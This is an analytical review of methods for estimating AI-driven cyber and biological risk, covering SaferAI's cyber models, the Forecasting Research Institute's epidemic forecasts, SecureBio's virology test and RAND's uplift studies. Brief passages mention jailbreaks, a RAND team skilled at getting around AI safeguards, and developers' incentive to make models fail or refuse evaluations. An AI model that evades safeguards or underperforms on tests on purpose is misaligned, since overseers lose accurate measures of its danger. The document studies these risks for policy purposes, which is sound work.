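| Public benchmarks | They are cheap, work for many models and allow estimates for future AI | It has no access to developers' private tests and abuse records |
| Simulated experts | Few people know both AI and cybersecurity, and the work takes them weeks | It has a small budget |
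| Damage in dollars | One unit makes scenarios easier to compare | Its staff have a background in corporate risk management |
| Published parameters | Critics can point to the exact number they dispute | It wants to show regulators that numbers are feasible |

Lack of access is a good explanation for SaferAI's use of benchmarks, though SaferAI doesn't give it as a reason. SaferAI took the scores from public leaderboards and developers' system cards, and some scores were months old. It also says future work could use more privileged data, as a Google study of cyberattacks did. But SaferAI wanted estimates for future models too, and access wouldn't have been enough for those, because even a developer can't run an experiment on a model that doesn't exist yet.

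Budget only partly explains why SaferAI used simulated experts. At $10,000 each, human panels for the other eight scenarios would have cost about $80,000, which is a lot for a small nonprofit but probably not impossible. Recruiting enough experts would have been harder. Eight new panels of nine would have required 72 experts, and at the previous acceptance rate, SaferAI would have had to invite about 340. Asking the same nine people to do all eight scenarios would have taken over a year, at eight weeks per scenario.

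Measuring harm in dollars fits Malcolm Murray's background at Gartner, since companies often express cyber risk as an expected yearly loss. But someone without that background might well have chosen dollars too, because most data on cybercrime is about money. Dollars work well for ransomware but less well for other scenarios, since a power cut can kill people and stolen missile designs are hard to price. SaferAI recognises that attacks can cause deaths and other harms, but it leaves them out to keep the models simple.

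SaferAI openly wants to persuade regulators to set limits on expected harm, as they do for aircraft and nuclear plants. It presents the cyber models as a first attempt that others can correct. It has a share in a European Commission contract and has begun helping public bodies build risk models, so it would probably get more work if regulators adopted this approach. That gives it a reason to make the method look practical. But it also warns readers not to rely on its numbers and has published many of its own mistakes, which a group that mainly wanted to sell the method would be less likely to do.

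### Whether two benchmarks say enough about newer models

Cybench probably no longer distinguishes between the strongest models. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and the leading models of early 2025 solved about 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved between 55% and 60% that autumn. If progress continued at the same pace, the best models would have solved all of Cybench's tasks during 2026. BountyBench may have stayed useful for longer, because the best score that SaferAI could find in 2025 was 12.5%.

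Murray and colleagues say a benchmark is useless for comparing models once the models get nearly perfect scores. Their late-2025 estimates are therefore mainly of historical interest now. For a model that has mastered both benchmarks, the relevant figure is in the last column of the table above. But a model with abilities far beyond what the benchmarks test would get exactly the same figure, so the method can't show how much more dangerous it is.

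One critic of the method has argued that benchmark scores are weak evidence of the likely impact of a model such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. He would instead show experts everything known about a model and ask them directly how much damage it would cause in a year. He thinks this would be more accurate because experts could allow for reactions that SaferAI's models leave out, such as more criminals attempting attacks if they become very profitable and companies spending more on defence if losses grow.

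In SaferAI's baseline, each gang of ten collects about $2.1 million a year in ransom. If AI doubled the success rate, each would collect $4.2 million, which would surely attract newcomers. SaferAI asks about the number of gangs and the success rate separately, and its calculation doesn't make one rise with the other. Experts may consider the connection anyway, but the method doesn't require them to.

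SaferAI's staff replied that experts had found narrow questions easier, and that a standard textbook cites three studies in which breaking a question into parts gave better estimates. Those studies are old and weren't about AI. The staff also said that people who answer one broad question may be imagining quite different attacks, and that a single total doesn't show defenders which step to work on. The critic answered that if experts agree on every small question but not on the total, they must disagree about the model that connects the two, and SaferAI's method hides this.

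I think the critic is probably right about forecasting total damage, and SaferAI is probably right about finding the source of a disagreement. A reader can dispute SaferAI's 40% share of gangs but can do very little with a total alone. SaferAI could easily combine the two approaches by asking each panel for a direct estimate first and then comparing it with the calculated one. It says it would like to do this but has lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

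SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. It is working to add other evidence, including tests in which AI attacks a realistic simulated network, records of what models do during tests, and reports of real incidents. It has also begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It is taking a more qualitative approach to the risk that people lose control of AI.

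SaferAI has yet to compare its estimates with real attacks, but Murray and colleagues do make one prediction that others could check. In one of their ransomware models, attacks per gang rise substantially once AI has mastered BountyBench, and they expect companies that track cybercrime to be able to see the rise. The simulated estimates for small companies would be harder to test, because the most likely number of attempts rises only from 200 to 250. Ransomware figures can change by more than that in a year without any clear link to AI. In one survey that SaferAI cites, the average cost of recovery fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025.

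## The Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic forecasts: who made them and how

For epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people to estimate the total risk directly, roughly as SaferAI's critic recommends. In its July 2025 study, participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities, or if developers and governments adopted certain safeguards. Readers can't dispute the separate factors behind an estimate that has none, so it matters even more who answered and how they understood the question.

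### The panel and its questions

The institute ran the survey between December 2024 and February 2025. It looked for experts among the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at biosecurity think tanks. It invited about 1,500 experts and told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. Of these, 46 (about 3%) completed the survey. The institute chose the 22 superforecasters for their strong results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

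Neither the Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo nor its blog post about the study includes how much participants were paid, so a reader would have to check the full study. Pay can affect who takes part, because a busy professor is unlikely to spend a day or two on a survey for little money unless the subject already interests her.

Participants first gave a forecast for 2028 without any conditions, then considered thirteen scenarios about what AI could do by early 2026. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT, SecureBio's test of practical troubleshooting. In another, it did well on long written questions about creating biological threats.

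The institute asked participants to assume that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. It then added two sets of safeguards to the scenario. Developers would keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders.

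| Condition | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on the VCT | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' results were similar, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

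The safeguards together removed about nine-tenths of the increase from AI. The 0.4% forecast applies only if private weights, protection against jailbreaks and screening are all in place. It doesn't apply if anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is the experts' overall forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever help they expected attackers to get from AI by then. It may also include accidents. In the institute's later survey, Parry and colleagues counted laboratory leaks as "human-caused" along with deliberate attacks. If the 2025 study did the same, part of the 0.3% isn't misuse risk.

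### What the medians hide

The memo's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each expert median. The interval shows how much the median might change if the institute surveyed a similar group again, not the range of the experts' opinions. It would shrink as more people took part, even if they disagreed just as strongly.

Answers in the later survey varied widely. The middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, those figures mean an average of 5 and 1,000 deaths a year, respectively. A government might reasonably ignore the lower risk but spend heavily to reduce the higher one.

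Forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. The reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model gave a low, middle and high value for each forecast. Their median range was 0.01% to 1% a year without the AI help he described and 0.1% to 3.3% with it.

Medians can also misrepresent how much people think AI matters. Here are three invented experts:

| Expert | Without the new AI ability | With it | Change |
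|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 2% | ×200 |
| B | 0.3% | 0.3% | None |
| C | 1% | 1.5% | ×1.5 |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.5% | ×5 |

The medians rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, as they did in the study, but none of the three experts expects a fivefold increase. To find out how much a typical participant thinks AI matters, the institute would have to calculate each person's change and take the median.

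### Why such small probabilities are hard to estimate

Most people have little practice distinguishing a 0.3% chance from a 0.03% chance. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, written with the institute, Morris (2023) explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them. Asking about an epidemic could therefore raise people's estimates of its probability.

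The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the institute's report on an earlier tournament, included a survey of college graduates about existential risk from AI. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the institute asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds for other unlikely events. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the tournament's participants were probably less affected, because most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would be enough to turn 0.3% into 0.0005%.

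The fivefold increase may be more reliable than either figure alone, because if the wording doubles both of a person's answers, the ratio between them stays the same. But asking someone about thirteen AI abilities in turn suggests that each one ought to matter. Several quite different abilities produced the same median of 1.5%, so participants may have been reacting to the general idea of much better AI rather than to the specific ability.

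A very low estimate has another weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe. An expert who calculates a small probability is really giving the probability if her argument is sound. Suppose she concludes that the risk is 0.1% a year, but there is a 5% chance that she has made a serious mistake and the risk is really 5%. Her overall estimate should be:

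0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

Nearly three quarters of that comes from the possibility that she is wrong. Two experts who agree completely about the biology could therefore give very different totals if one is more confident in her reasoning.

### Why events can hardly settle the question

Suppose one forecaster says 0.3% a year and another says 1.5%. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the first gave that result a 99.7% chance and the second gave it 98.5%, so the year tells us almost nothing about which of them was right. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower forecast by ten to one:

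(0.997 ÷ 0.985)^190 ≈ 10

A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one. People would probably remember the forecaster who had warned them and forget those who had given equally high forecasts for disasters that never came. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that judging forecasts only by extreme events can discredit even the most skilful ones. It also cites Philip Tetlock, now the institute's chief scientist, who found that the experts with the most media attention tended to be the least accurate.

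Even after an epidemic, people might disagree about whether humans caused it. The institute planned for this in its earlier tournament, which included a question about pathogens escaping from laboratories. Williams explains in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that a panel of experts would judge each outbreak. If the panel thought there was a 30% chance that the pathogen had come from a laboratory, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event.

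### The forecast that could be checked

The institute also asked when AI would outperform the best of the five virologist teams on the VCT. OpenAI's o3 reached that level by April 2025, at least five years before the median participant expected. AI had probably also reached the required standard on the long written questions about biological threats.

The participants may have misjudged human performance as well as AI. The Forecasting Research Institute set the human standard only after the survey, so participants had to guess how well a team of virologists would do. Someone who expected the team to score far higher than it did would have forecast too late a date, even with a fairly accurate view of AI. But this probably doesn't explain all of such a large error about something only months away.

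The panel's other forecast dates are therefore probably too late as well. Most of the experts expected the abilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, so anyone planning safeguards around those dates should allow for much less time.

The error doesn't show that the 1.5% is too low. In the later survey, participants made the opposite mistake about practical help, expecting 27% of novices with AI to complete the laboratory tasks when only 5% did. The two panels may have included different people, but the results suggest that experts can underestimate how quickly AI passes written tests and overestimate how much passing them implies about its help in a laboratory. Raising every estimate to correct for the first mistake could make the second one worse.

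Parry and colleagues' survey gives a good reason to doubt that the risk is now 1.5% a year, even though AI has passed the VCT threshold. The institute began work on the survey after August 2025, when the VCT result was already public, and participants still gave a median of 0.3% for 2028. Their event also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should have made the figure higher, if anything.

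One explanation is that the later panel contained different people, some of whom may not have known about the VCT result. The later panel may also have expected safeguards to offset much of the danger. The first survey's wording could also explain the difference. Someone who expects AI to pass a test in 2032, but is asked to imagine it passing by early 2026, may picture a world in which AI is advancing extremely fast in every field. Her 1.5% forecast would then include dangers that have little to do with the test. If AI passes the test without those other advances, she has no reason to keep her forecast at 1.5%.

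The later survey doesn't prove the first panel was wrong. The institute could get much better evidence by asking the original 68 participants to forecast again, now that they know AI has passed the test.

### Who counts as an expert

Most of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, but 11 reported it in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. This expertise qualifies them well to judge how hard it is to make a virus, but Righetti's model of lone attackers has six factors, including how many people would try in a given year, how often someone would stop them and whether the virus would spread. A virologist may know no more than other educated people about what makes someone attempt mass murder. People who study terrorism or investigate crimes would know more, but the memo doesn't list them among the groups the institute recruited from.

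Knowing a subject well can even make it harder to predict how beginners will do. In the later survey, the median virologist expected 30% of novices without AI to complete the laboratory tasks, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. In the trial itself, 6.6% did. The virologists may have guessed too high because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn these techniques. But the survey included only 17 virologists, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested between groups of forecasters was statistically significant at the 5% level. The forecasts were also compared with the results of only one trial.

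The institute's broader record doesn't favour superforecasters as clearly. Its paper *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and experts on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, and finds that the two groups did about equally well overall. So the superforecasters' status alone isn't a good reason to prefer their estimate of epidemic risk. Short-term results also don't show who is better at judging very rare events.

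### How the earlier tournament chose its biology experts

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other. Only 14 of the experts specialised in biological risk, and eight of those were graduate students.

The institute recruited experts partly by contacting organisations that work on existential risk. According to a passage from the tournament report quoted in a comment on Morris's post, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use money and careers to do the most good, and many of its members think preventing global catastrophes should be a priority. Williams warns that the tournament's biology experts aren't a representative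 sample of their field.

The table gives the median forecasts of the superforecasters and biology experts.

| Event | Superforecasters | Biology experts |
|---|---|---|
| A natural pathogen kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 0.85% |
| An engineered pathogen does so | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| Number of biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, by 2050 | 2 | 3.4 |
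| Number of biological attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, by 2050 | 0.19 | 0 |

Each figure for attacks is the median for states plus the median for other groups. The institute collected the forecasts in the first three rows through a separate survey because it worried that discussing the worst cases in a group might produce dangerous ideas.

The experts' median estimate of the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 1%, about a hundred times the superforecasters'. But only seven of the 14 biology experts completed the final survey, so that 1% is the middle of just seven answers. The experts' estimate rose slightly over the tournament, which could mean that the discussions made them more worried or that less worried experts dropped out. The superforecasters' estimate fell by a factor of ten, so the groups ended further apart than they began.

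The biology experts were more worried than the superforecasters about the largest disasters but expected fewer attacks that killed 100,000 people. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes to disaster. The experts may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The form of the question may also explain the mismatch. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of one attack may write "0" when asked how many attacks to expect, because zero is the most likely number.

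### Whether recruitment could have changed the 2025 result

The 2025 study used a wider range of sources and a better-qualified panel than the tournament did. But people who go to workshops on AI and biosecurity, or who will spend up to 15 hours on a survey about the subject, are probably more worried about it than most biologists. One critic argues that the results shouldn't change readers' views much, because the response rate was 3%.

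A rough calculation shows how much recruitment could have affected the median. The memo doesn't give the number of experts from each source, but if ten of the 46 came from such workshops and all ten gave answers above the median, removing them would move the median to about the 39th percentile of the original answers. If those answers were as widely spread as in the later survey, and evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between the lower quartile and the median, the new median would be about 0.05%, a sixth of the published figure. Removing ten people with low answers instead would raise the published median to only about 0.5%. A few people usually can't shift a median much, but they can when opinions are this far apart.

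The best evidence that this didn't happen is that the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their forecasting results rather than their interest in biology, gave answers similar to the experts'. But both groups answered the same questions, so wording that raised one group's estimates could have raised the other's too.

In the later survey, Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 participants who had best predicted the laboratory trial, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median forecast for a large outbreak was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all participants. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within either group, so using only the most accurate people wouldn't have changed the overall result much. Medians for each source of recruits would be a more direct test, and the institute could publish them without naming anyone, as long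 as the groups weren't too small.

### What the funder's interests can explain

The institute's choice of topic and its threshold of 100,000 deaths fit Coefficient Giving's concern about catastrophes. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be one of the worst in modern history, but it wouldn't count in this study. The institute also asks about smaller disasters, though. The tournament had questions about attacks that killed 1,000 people, and a 2026 survey included questions about events caused by AI that killed as few as 50.

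Funders' interests may also help explain which safeguards the institute tested. Seth Donoughe, one of the study's authors, works at SecureBio, the receiving charity for a grant that Jaan Tallinn recommended for the DNA-screening project SecureDNA. Mandatory screening would probably increase demand for that service. The conflict is mild, because the participants supplied the numbers and screening is an obvious measure to ask about, but it is a reason to ask which other safeguards the authors considered and left out.

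The funder's concerns don't easily explain the answers. In the tournament, the superforecasters estimated a far lower risk of extinction from engineered pathogens than the experts did, and the institute published both figures. It also reported that its 2025 panel had badly misjudged AI progress, and that AI helped novices in the laboratory much less than most of its later panel had expected. The institute would have had little reason to publicise that last result if it only wanted to please a worried donor.

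### The 2026 follow-ups

After learning the results of the laboratory trial, 65 of the 77 participants in the later survey gave new forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. This convergence may not reflect greater accuracy, because participants had also seen each other's forecasts and may have just moved towards the middle.

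Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the results of a repeat trial would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7%. If half of the novices with AI succeeded, it would be 1.3%, close to the 1.25% that the 2025 panel gave for a scenario in which AI helped half of non-experts make influenza virus. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. A new trial could check those predictions far sooner than anyone could check a forecast of an epidemic.

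For cyber risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives forecasts of cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which were nearly $21 billion in 2025.

| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress to 2030 | Median expert, rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
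| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The $24 billion gap in 2031 isn't comparable to SaferAI's uplift estimates. SaferAI compares attacks with AI to attacks with little or no AI, while the institute compares rapid progress with slow progress, and criminals would have AI in both cases. The institute's figures also include many kinds of online fraud that SaferAI didn't model, and leave out losses nobody reports to the FBI.

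Even the forecast for rapid AI progress looks low compared with recent growth. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year, and at that rate would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert predicted $70 billion with rapid AI progress, although experts gave a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion. Growth may well slow, and three years is a short period for measuring a trend. But these were experts in AI, not cybercrime, so they may have known too little about the crime, much as the epidemic panel knew too little about AI. The FBI's total for 2026 will be an early test of their forecasts.

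## Tests, trials and trend data from SecureBio, RAND and Epoch AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 1.5% epidemic forecast assumes that AI has reached a certain score on SecureBio's virology test, the VCT, so the forecast's usefulness depends partly on what that score measures. RAND has compared people planning attacks with and without AI, and Epoch AI tracks how fast AI is improving and has examined developers' own biological tests. A risk modeller still has to estimate the chance of an epidemic from such results, and most of the disagreement is about how to do that.

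### How SecureBio built its virology test

According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratories. SecureBio recruited people with at least a year of graduate-level virology research, and they averaged nearly six. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks what caused the problem or what to do next. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous.

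SecureBio gave virologists only questions about methods they had named as their specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

It seems odd that specialists would get almost four out of five questions wrong in their own field. The marking is probably part of the reason. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI, explain that the virologists had to choose every correct statement from a list and none of the wrong ones. Suppose that each list has five statements and that a virologist judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If her mistakes are unrelated, her chance of getting the whole question right is:

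0.74⁵ ≈ 22%

Someone who judges 85% of the statements correctly would score 44%. In this invented example, getting just 11 more judgements right in every hundred doubles the score. That is a real advantage, but a smaller one than you would expect from comparing the two scores.

SecureBio counts an answer as right if a few virologists agreed on it, and individual experts matched that consensus less often than SecureBio had expected. It thinks the models do better than individual experts because they have learned from the written advice of many specialists. A high score means that a model gives the advice a small group of experts would agree on, which is probably good advice most of the time.

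Models have since improved. In one pre-release assessment, SecureBio found that the model outscored every human expert on its question-based tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places a newer model, Beam, among the best on the VCT's text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1%.

A score on the current VCT, or on its text-only part, isn't directly comparable to o3's 43.8%. The test now has 279 questions, of which 172 need an image and 107 don't. The original was longer but had only 101 text-only questions, so the change involved more than removing questions.

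### Why the questions are private

SecureBio shares the full set of questions only with selected groups, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. This restriction makes sense because models would probably learn the questions and answers in training if they were on the web, and a higher score would then no longer show better troubleshooting. The answers also give practical advice on methods that someone could misuse.

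The drawback is that most outsiders can't check the answer key for mistakes. It probably contains some, since SecureBio noticed a few cases in which AI models consistently gave different answers from the experts. The models might be making the same mistake, or the experts might be wrong. It becomes harder to tell which as models get better than the people who write the tests.

Keeping the test questions secret also gives some interested parties better access than most critics have. Developers' safety teams can get the questions, although developers have the most to gain from training a model to refuse to answer them or get them wrong.

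Academics could fix part of this without publishing anything dangerous. An outside panel could check 50 randomly chosen questions and report only the share of answers it disputes. If 10% of the whole answer key were wrong, the panel's figure would usually be within about 8 percentage points of that, which is close enough to distinguish a test with a few bad questions from a badly flawed one.

### From answering questions to working in a laboratory

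SecureBio acknowledges that the VCT doesn't measure danger directly, because it covers standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes. It also partly accepts the objection that only someone with training could ask such detailed questions, but replies that manuals, tutorials and AI itself can get a beginner to the point where they need expert help.

The virologists' answers about their own work show that a test score can be a poor guide to practical use. SecureBio asked some of them whether an AI that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. But all of them said no when asked whether they used AI in their work.

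SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that the strongest evidence would come from uplift studies on biological tasks. Tests like the VCT are cheaper and quicker, and a developer can run them on every new model. They help in deciding when a more expensive study is worth doing.

### RAND's comparison of planning teams

RAND published an interim report on AI and biological attacks in 2023. According to its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces in *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, AI could produce worrying text, but whether this would help a real attacker was a question for future research. Some press coverage was more dramatic. TechRound, following *The Guardian*, opened its story with AI giving effective advice on disguising the purchase of dangerous organisms.

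Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the full results in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, with three teams in each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two AI models. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an attack plan.

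Four biology experts and four security experts then used the Delphi method to score the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND multiplied the biology and security scores and took the square root, so a plan that was strong in one respect but hopeless in the other would score badly.

| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
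| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the teams with AI scored 0.22 points lower than those without it. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.64), and no plan was good enough to work.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. Their numbers don't support quite so firm a statement. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. RAND acknowledged that it could only have detected a difference of about one point, and said that detecting 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The usual two-sided test would need more than that. The difference was 0.49 times its standard error and would have to reach 1.96 times, so the number of teams would have to grow by a factor of:

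(1.96 ÷ 0.49)² = 16

That would be about 190 teams.

RAND also ran three extra teams, and their results suggest that a team's members mattered more than its access to AI. Two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI came last and third from last, although both had an AI model. A team skilled at getting around AI safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. It started late and was left out of the judges' discussion, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Even with a similar deduction, it would probably have come second. RAND attributed the team's success to careful reading of the scientific literature rather than to AI.

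### Criticism of the study

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought RAND had overstated its result. He quoted RAND's announcement as saying that large language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack by a non-state group, although the exercise tested only planning. He also pointed out that the exercise had very few teams, that a single score doesn't show why a plan failed, and that RAND didn't name the models.

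RAND had already conceded some of this, writing in its report that the results "could not disprove the existence of risk" and proposing more teams and more detailed scoring for future studies. It left the models unnamed so that readers wouldn't judge a particular product by a few examples. That is a weak reason, because without the names nobody can repeat the test or check whether a newer version behaves differently.

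Because the models aren't named, readers also can't tell whether either was Anthropic's. If one was, RAND may have had a conflict of interest, since its president, Jason Matheny, was a trustee at Anthropic for part of 2023. RAND thanked the AI companies that had provided secure access to the models.

All 45 team members and four of the eight judges came from RAND or Gryphon Scientific, so there was little separation between the people taking part and the people judging them. Gryphon also helped design the study. Model A's safeguards led it to refuse many detailed questions, and its users often went back to ordinary searches. RAND therefore learned how much two models helped with safeguards in place, but little about what they could have done without them.

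Walsh discussed a similar experiment by OpenAI, which found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in finding information about biological threats. Critics objected to a statistical correction in the analysis, because the difference would have been significant without it. Walsh saw no easy way to fund such work. People will suspect a conflict of interest if a developer pays for its own study, but a nonprofit may not get access to the developer's unreleased or modified models.

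### RAND's later, more worried papers

Almost two years after the planning study, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that AI models can already guide a motivated person through developing a biological weapon.

Brent and McKelvey mainly dispute the idea that tacit knowledge protects us. Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words, such as recognising from experience that cells look unhealthy. Brent and McKelvey argue that much of it can be broken down into steps that an AI can explain. They point to a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself, largely from online sources, to do difficult chemistry. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they consider his work more complex than the laboratory methods used with animal viruses. They also had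 conversations with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged the models' laboratory guidance to be accurate.

Mouton and colleagues' 2024 study compared what people produced with and without AI, while Brent and McKelvey assessed AI's answers. AI has to give accurate instructions to help someone, but that person also has to understand them, notice errors and carry them out. The terrorist's case could even be evidence against a large effect from AI, since he managed without it.

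*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, RAND, 2026) tested whether seven AI models could choose and run specialised biology software. Many of the models scored around 80% on simple questions about which program to use, but did worse when the question described a realistic project. The models could run the software, but not reliably, and those with private weights often refused. Lee and colleagues concluded that AI might make such software easier for non-experts to use, and that this justified more testing.

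| | 2024 planning study | 2025 paper | 2026 software study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Two from 2023, unnamed | Three from 2024 | Seven, named |
| Method | Teams with and without AI | Case study and conversations | AI performing tasks |
| Authors | Mouton, Lucas, Guest | Brent, McKelvey | Fifteen, including Guest |
| Stated funding | Gifts and income from operations | Not on RAND's web page for the paper | Gifts, grants and income from operations, with seven donors named |
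| Conclusion | No significant difference | AI already increases the risk | AI can do many of the first steps |

The models, the methods and most of the authors changed, so it is impossible to say which change led to the later papers' more worrying conclusions. A change of funder is a poor explanation, because Open Philanthropy had already given RAND $30 million by the end of 2023, including $14 million for biosecurity, and RAND still published a reassuring result in January 2024. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and Jaan Tallinn are among the seven donors to the 2026 study. RAND's disclosure of its funders did improve, since the earlier report mentioned only "gifts from RAND supporters".

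### What Epoch AI adds

Epoch AI's Ho and Berg asked whether developers' own biological tests measure the real risk. They looked at eight developers in June 2025 and found no published biological results from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

Ho and Berg thought the VCT was considerably more informative than the other common benchmarks, most of which the best models had nearly mastered. They also wrote that a very low score on a benchmark is good evidence that a model adds little risk, because a model that can't answer the questions is unlikely to be much help. They considered a high score ambiguous, because the test leaves out most of what makes the real task hard.

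Ho and Berg could say much less about developers' private tests, because developers had published so little about them. In one Anthropic trial, for example, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. People without AI scored 25%, and Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times that, or 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether a score above 100% was even possible. They accepted that some secrecy prevents misuse, but pointed out that developers also left out harmless details and have an incentive to test or report too little.

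For that reason, they suggested putting more trust in outside testers such as SecureBio and RAND. SecureBio's Seth Donoughe and Jasper Götting were among those who commented on the article, so its praise for outside testers and the VCT isn't entirely independent. The argument may still be right, and the article also criticizes outside groups for rarely publishing tests and often leaving models unnamed.

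Risk modellers can extend Epoch AI's trend data to estimate when AI will reach a given score on a test. On the VCT, the best Claude model scored 33.6% in October 2024 and o3 scored 43.8% the following April, a rise of about ten points in six months. To turn a score into risk, modellers also need to know how much each extra point improves someone's chance of success in a laboratory, which data on AI scores can't show.

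Trend data also become less useful when a test gets too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains came mostly on the hardest questions, which RAND considers more relevant to real risks. An average over all the questions could therefore understate progress on the ones that matter most.

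### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best available evidence on how test scores translate into laboratory success. The Forecasting Research Institute's later panel tried to predict the results of this trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. A random half could use AI and the internet, and the others had only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the methods, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked.

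The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

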